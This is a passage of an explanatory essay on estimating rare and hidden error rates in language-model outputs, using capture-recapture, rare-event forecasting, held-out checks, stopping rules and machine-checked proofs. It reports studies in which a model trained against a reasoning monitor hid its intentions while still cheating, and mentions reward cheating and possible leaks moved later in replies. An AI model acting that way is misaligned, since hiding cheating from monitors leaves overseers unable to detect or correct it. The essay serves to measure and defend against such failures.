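| Everyday questions | 80% | 50% | 1% | 80% | 1.25% |
| Programming | 20% | 50% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

Reviewers reject 1.2% of the outputs they see. Correcting for real use alone raises the estimated failure rate to 1.5%. Also correcting for the errors reviewers miss raises it to 5.6%.

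### What errors seen only once reveal

Some capture-recapture estimators use the error types found only once to estimate how many are left. Such finds also give a more direct estimate of a rate. If s error types have each occurred once in n outputs, the chance that the next output contains a type nobody has seen is about

s / n.

I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. When each of the n outputs is compared with all the others, exactly s of them have an error type that no other output has, so s/n is the share of outputs whose error type would have been new. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because each output is compared with n − 1 others instead of n.

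Suppose reviewers read 2,000 outputs and find 8 error types once and 5 types twice, along with some more common ones. The estimate is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. To get an approximate 95% upper limit, let m be the number of types seen exactly twice and calculate

(s + 1.64 × √(s + 2m)) / n.

This gives 0.75%, nearly twice the estimate. The approximation is poor when there are only a few such types, and it fails when there are none.

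Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, describe how Marcel Böhme brought Good's estimate into software testing. Böhme treated bugs as species and used s/n to estimate the risk that a fuzzing tool had missed a bug, and so to decide when to stop running it. Because a fuzzer's inputs are generated by a machine, his result applies to those inputs. The paper proposes applying s/n to reports from people who try a product before release. It argues that this gives an upper limit on the share of users who will meet an undiscovered defect, without an operational profile or an estimate of the total number of defects.

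The limit holds only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples, and in those cases a developer who relied on it would have been too optimistic.

With 100 reports, the estimate was high enough in 89% of samples. But in about 89% of samples, the reports already covered all 20 defects, so there was nothing left to underestimate. Whenever any defects were still missing, their combined true share was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if five or more defects had appeared exactly once, which almost never happens with 100 reports, so the "upper bound" must have failed nearly every time a defect was missing.

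The meaning of s/n also depends on what n counts. Suppose 10,000 people try a model, 200 of them each report one error, and 20 error types appear in exactly one report. The chance that the next report describes a new error type is 20/200, or 10%, while the chance that the next user reports a new type is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call each report a draw from the user population, but every draw in their simulation is an encounter with a defect, so their 29.3% is a share of encounters. It would be a share of users only if every user met a defect.

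They acknowledge that public bug archives are unsuitable, because people usually file a defect once however many users it affects, so almost every defect would count as seen once. The method needs automatic records of how many users each defect affects, and they had none, so they tested it only on invented populations.

They also argue that s/n covers a defect that users can't reach until somebody fixes another one, because no more users can reach the hidden defect than reached the one in front of it. That is true of the product as it stands, but may not hold after a fix. Suppose 30% of users run into a crash at sign-in. The crash appears in many reports, so it adds nothing to s. Once programmers fix it, those users go on to whatever is behind it, which could fail for all of them. Retraining an AI model on users' reports raises the same problem.

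Hidden errors pose a more basic difficulty, because a report exists only if a user noticed something. If an error occurs in 2% of outputs and users notice it once in every 10,000 occurrences, then in 2,000 outputs it occurs about 40 times, and the chance that anyone reports it is 0.4%. The error will almost certainly leave s/n unchanged. If users noticed every kind of error with the same probability c, dividing s/n by c would correct the estimate, but this division cannot account for an error that never appears in the reports.

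### Forecasting the riskiest requests

People use language models so much that failures too rare to appear in testing can become routine after release, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million requests have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows a certain unwanted behaviour. A request may have produced only harmless answers so far and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The paper then extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test to the riskiest ones that a much larger number of users would send.

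They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern called a Gumbel tail. If S is the share of requests that score higher than ψ, then

ln S ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests in a test start at a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% start at one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

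Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

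Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because it is quick to compute. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still good, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether at least one request would produce the behaviour in more than half of its answers. Both methods used a fixed piece of text to define a failure, which is reasonable for a dangerous recipe but not for a subtly wrong legal argument, because no keyword would identify one.

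The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users begin to ask for different things. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests.

### Why the forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' messages that a dataset had marked as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with a word from a list of offensive words. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, the forecast from 250 test messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for the 2,050 messages that represented later use.

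Their analysis divides the forecast's error into several parts. Chance usually makes the forecast slightly too high when it relies on the top ten scores. A tail that curves away from the straight line can make it too high or too low. The part most relevant to hidden errors arises when a rare kind of request is missing from the test but appears in later use. The line then describes only the ordinary requests, and the forecast can be far too low. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because a single AI model wrote all the requests for each substance, while real users are more varied.

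Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. Without a safeguard, however, the training improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of revealing the password from about 11% to more than 50%.

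The score in that game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later. The researchers tested for this with a held-out check. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model gave away the password 388 times, and the trained model never did. They recommend such checks for any model trained this way.

### Measuring failures too rare to sample

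Other researchers have looked for cheaper ways to measure how often a known failure occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure common first and then calculate backwards. Safety training changes the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. Their method reverses this change and continues in the same direction, past the untrained model, until the failure appears often enough to count:

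ln p(α) = ln p(untrained) + α × [ln p(untrained) − ln p(trained)] + constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the untrained one. In the main example, the model has to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through the time the comparison takes. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, which a program can recognise. At an α of 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs, or 12%. The token probabilities in those 124 outputs also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α. If lowering α by 1 divided the rate by 5, for instance, lowering it by 5.5 to reach the trained model would bring the rate to about one in 58,000.

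Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers measured directly. The method could estimate rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled outputs, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. But it estimates the rate of only one specified failure at a time and requires full access to the model from before and after training. It also relies on reversing the training to make the failure more common. An error that training made more common, because reviewers kept approving it, would probably become rarer instead.

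*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs without altering the model. The method has the model begin many answers, then uses signals from inside the model to repeatedly shift effort to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for judging such methods, with separately adjustable penalties for estimates that are too low and too high. This suits safety work, where an estimate that is too low usually does more harm.

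All these techniques measure failures that someone has already defined, so they can't count hidden errors until an audit exposes them. After auditors notice that a model's programs mishandle repeated values, for example, they can write a test that includes the list 3, 3 and run it on any number of new programs. If developers keep that test out of training, it can measure how often the error still occurs in each later version of the model, even if the original reviewers never learn to spot it.

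## Deciding when more review and training stops being informative

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model makes a certain error in 1% of outputs, and a 50% chance that it never makes it. Reviewers check 500 outputs and don't find the error. If they catch 60% of such errors, they would find none only 5% of the time when the model does make the error, so the probability that it does falls from 50% to about 5%. But if training has made the error so convincing that reviewers catch only 2% of cases, they would find none 90% of the time when the model makes it, and the probability falls only to 47.5%. Reviewers would then have to check about 15,000 outputs without finding the error to bring the probability down to 5%.

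In general, let P be the probability that the error is present before the review, q the share of outputs it affects, and c the share of those that reviewers catch. After n outputs with no finds, the probability is

Ps / (Ps + 1 − P), where s = (1 − cq)^n.

The team usually doesn't know c. Say it considers values of 60% and zero equally likely. After 500 outputs with no finds, the probability that the error is present is 34.4%. More outputs with no finds can never bring it below a third, because reviewers who can't see the error would approve every output. Review has stopped being informative about this error, and only a better estimate of c would help.

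Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give a cautious way to include such doubts. If someone has a doubt of x that a system's failure rate is below y, the chance that the next use fails is at most

x + y − xy.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the system always fails if the belief about its failure rate is wrong. If that belief is a rate of at most one in 1,000, held with 1% doubt, the upper limit on the probability of failure is about 1.1%, and the doubt accounts for 1 percentage point of it. Longer testing reduces doubt that comes from having seen too few outputs, but not doubt that comes from suspecting that reviewers overlook failures.

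### Signals to check as finds dry up

A team can check these signals in order, starting with those that need only the existing review record:

| Signal | If few errors are left | If few errors are visible |
|---|---|---|
| New and repeated error types | New types become rare | The same |
| Laplace's trend test | Finds slow down | The same |
| Fitted total | Settles | The same |
| Fresh seeded errors | Reviewers catch as many as before | Reviewers catch fewer |
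| Reviewers new to the model | Find mostly known types | Find types that nobody has listed |
| Held-out check | Improves along with the review record | Improves less, or gets worse |

As reviewers keep checking one version of a model, more and more of the errors they find are repeats of types they have already seen. Neither the new types nor the repeats include errors that reviewers can't recognise, but the repeats do show whether reviewers are still paying attention. For example, reviewers might find 60 errors in the first 1,000 outputs, 30 of them new types. If they find 60 errors in the latest 1,000 outputs but only 3 are new types, they are as alert as before and have run out of new types they can recognise. If they find only 6 errors on the same kinds of task, 3 of them new types, they have started to miss errors they used to catch.

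Laplace's test checks whether new types are really becoming rarer, since a few long gaps can arise by chance. If reviewers find new types at a constant rate, the finds are spread evenly over the review, and their average time is about halfway through. For n finds in T hours, with an average time of A hours from the start, the test calculates

U = (A − T/2) / (T / √(12n)).

If the rate of finds is constant, U falls below −1.96 only about 2.5% of the time. If reviewers make 20 finds in 1,000 hours at an average time of 360 hours, U is −2.2, so finds are probably slowing down. The test should give a value near zero when applied to all finds, including repeats. A strongly negative value in that case suggests that the reviewers are tiring or the tasks have become easier. The test can confirm that finds are slowing down, but it is weak once they are rare. Four finds in 1,000 hours would need an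 average time below 217 hours to reach −1.96.

A stable fitted total is poor evidence by itself that few errors remain, because a growth curve can level off while most of the errors are still there. Fitting separate curves for reviewers who work in different ways is more useful. If the curve for people who read a model's programs levels off at 60 error types and the curve for people who run them levels off at 90, the total can't be 60.

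Of the signals listed, seeded errors are the earliest that can show whether the model is making fewer errors or reviewers are missing more of them. Suppose reviewers flag 24 wrong outputs per 1,000 before training and 6 after it. If they catch 60% of fresh seeded errors both times, the number of wrong outputs per 1,000 has fallen from about 40 to 10. If their catch rate has dropped to 15%, there are still about 40. The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the current version makes, or the test will measure how well reviewers catch mistakes the model has stopped making. With 50 seeded errors each time, the catch rate has to fall by about 20 percentage points for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

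New reviewers can expose errors that the old ones had stopped noticing or could never see. Brady and colleagues recommend that different testers work in parallel rather than one after another, because each will then find bugs more often. But a team that wants to measure the remaining errors has a reason to hold a few reviewers back, because reviewers who have already worked on the model can't later serve as new ones.

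New reviewers should also use different methods from the old ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so another tool that waits for crashes would miss most of them too. A different kind of reviewer can find many flaws in code that people have examined for decades. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that one run of an AI system found and validated 948 flaws in Linux that let a user gain more control of a computer than they should have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

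### Why some checks should stay out of training

Suppose a sample contains 100 wrong answers, and two checks each catch 80% of them independently. Developers train the model on one check until that check finds nothing, and hold out the other. If training removes only the errors the first check catches, 20 wrong answers remain, and the first check's count of zero can't be used to estimate them. The held-out check still catches about 16, and dividing that by its 80% catch rate gives the correct total of 20.

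Training on both checks would leave only 4 wrong answers, but neither check would find any of them. Holding one check out of training would leave 16 more wrong answers but would let developers measure what remains. Developers can keep some of those extra wrong answers from reaching users by using the held-out check to block bad outputs after release, as long as they don't train on the results.

The estimate also depends on the two checks missing different kinds of errors. If the held-out check catches only 4 of the 20 remaining errors, dividing by 80% gives an estimate of 5.

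Training can also teach a model to evade a check. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning. A little of this training helped, but too much led the model to hide its intentions while still cheating. They suggested that developers may need to avoid training hard against such monitors, and called what developers give up by doing so a "monitorability tax".

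Results from 2026 support both training on a check and withholding it. In *Countdown-Code*, penalising the cheating that researchers detected also reduced cheating on problems outside the training task, a benefit that developers give up when they withhold a check. But Schwarzer and Niekum needed a test of longer replies, kept out of training, to show that their model hadn't simply moved its password leaks to later in the reply. A sensible compromise is to train on cheap checks and hold out an expensive one, such as an expert audit of a few hundred outputs, which would add little to training anyway.

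Developers can make a held-out check unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose they make 20 versions of a model, each wrong in 5% of outputs, check 400 outputs from each and release the version with the best score. That score will typically show an error rate of about 3%, because the chosen version's sample happened to contain few errors. They need a fresh sample to learn that the true rate is still 5%.

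### Stopping rules after a failure

A stopping rule sets in advance how many outputs in a row must be correct before testing ends. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) develops such rules for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which requires 4,602 demands in a row without a failure.

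One proposal for software that failed during the test was to fix the fault and start the same test again. This ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Wright point out that software retested indefinitely will eventually pass, however bad it is.

They instead count all demands and all failures since testing began. The total needed depends on how one states the requirement:

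| Failures so far | Total for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total for a 90% chance of no failure in the next 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,450 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,298 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,147 |

Under the rule in the middle column, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must pass another 5,635 demands. If it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version must pass only 2,033 more, which is easier than the original test.

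Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule in the right-hand column, because people who depend on a system want to know whether it will work over some period of use. If one starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after n demands without a failure the chance that the next m also succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For 4,602 demands and the next 500, this is 90.2%. Each failure then adds about 4,850 demands to the total, so every test after a failure is longer than the original 4,602.

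The rules don't count a repair as an improvement, since the fault that programmers removed may have caused very few failures. They also don't account for a repair that creates a worse fault, which Littlewood and Wright admit isn't cautious enough. Retraining an AI model makes that possibility harder to ignore. A careful team could count the earlier failure but none of the earlier successes, and require about 9,450 correct outputs from the retrained model.

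In the reactor test, everyone accepted that testers could tell whether each demand had succeeded. If reviewers recognise only 60% of failures, the initial test has to grow from 4,602 outputs to about 7,700, or to about 230,000 if they recognise 2%.

### How low a failure rate testing can establish

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines requirements such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would fail about once every ten billion hours, so observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

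Reliability growth models have the same problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to an experiment in which removing bugs had reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. According to the curve, the program would meet the flight standard after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years on average.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the test record of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They argue that better growth models can't solve this problem, because the record contains too little information about rare failures.

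Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, so checking the outputs is usually a bigger obstacle than generating them. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, reviewers would have to check three million outputs without finding an error. At ten minutes each, that would take 500,000 hours, even if the reviewers never missed an error.

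### Stopping, restricting use or changing the detector

When reviewers are finding few new errors, another round is worth doing only if its result could change someone's decision. The team can reasonably stop if reviewers still catch newly seeded errors, new reviewers find little, and a held-out check also turns up few errors, provided that the failure rate supported by this evidence is low enough for the intended use. The team should still check a sample of real outputs occasionally, because users may start to bring different tasks.

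Stopping training is a separate decision. If an audit shows that reviewers now approve wrong answers more often than right ones, further training on their verdicts will tend to make the model worse. The team should stop that training at once, even if it still has a lot to learn about the model.

Restricting use makes sense when testing can't support the claim the team wanted to make. At the Sizewell B power station, the reactor's shutdown software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. A developer could likewise limit a model to tasks on which some other safeguard will catch its mistakes. This can reduce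 the harm from hidden errors without finding them, but the safeguard has to work when the model fails, so a second model with the same blind spots wouldn't be much help.

If the seeded errors or the newcomers show that reviewers are missing a lot, the team should change the detector. Of the three choices, only this one can reveal the errors that reviewers miss. The old growth curve will no longer apply after the change, so the number of errors found may jump even though the model is no worse.

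For software whose failure could kill people, NASA concluded that the required reliability was too high to measure and that developers had to use formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to a program's design. Such proofs used to take a lot of labor. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic produced 13 million lines of computer-checked proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

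### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks that computers had completed by that evening. One program checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

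The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
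4. Several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

A proof checker catches a false step no matter how plausible it looks, so training can't hide such a step by making it more convincing. Passing the check once is therefore very informative, and there is no need to fit a growth curve. If a proof has an even chance of being flawed, and the checker would accept one flawed proof in a million, passing once reduces the probability of a flaw to about one in a million.

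The checker can also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers over many years, until strong AI models arrived in 2026 and the number briefly spiked. People had found so few partly because the bugs were hard for them to find.

In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an old puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, passed both Lean's official checker and a separate one called nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, but the proof passed an older copy without the fix.

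Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind that the main checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search had found several more bugs in the official checker and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, though the Collatz case shows that two checkers can fail together.

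Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which AI wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still have a bug, so a second version uses a different programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

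People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as properly written, but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 mathematical results in 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed it did.

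Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most intricate definitions carefully. People have to review those lines and can miss errors in them, although 5,600 lines are far fewer than the whole proof.

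A passing check establishes the formal theorem, but the written proof that people read could still contain a mistake. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the written proof.

Most of what language models write, such as legal advice or a summary of a meeting, has no formal specification to check it against. Programs can often have one, but someone has to choose it. For example, a program that searches a list for two numbers with a given sum might keep only one copy of each number and so miss that 3 and 3 add up to 6. If the specification requires two entries at different positions in the list, no valid proof that the program meets it can exist. If it requires two different numbers, the program meets it, and a perfect checker will accept the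 proof.
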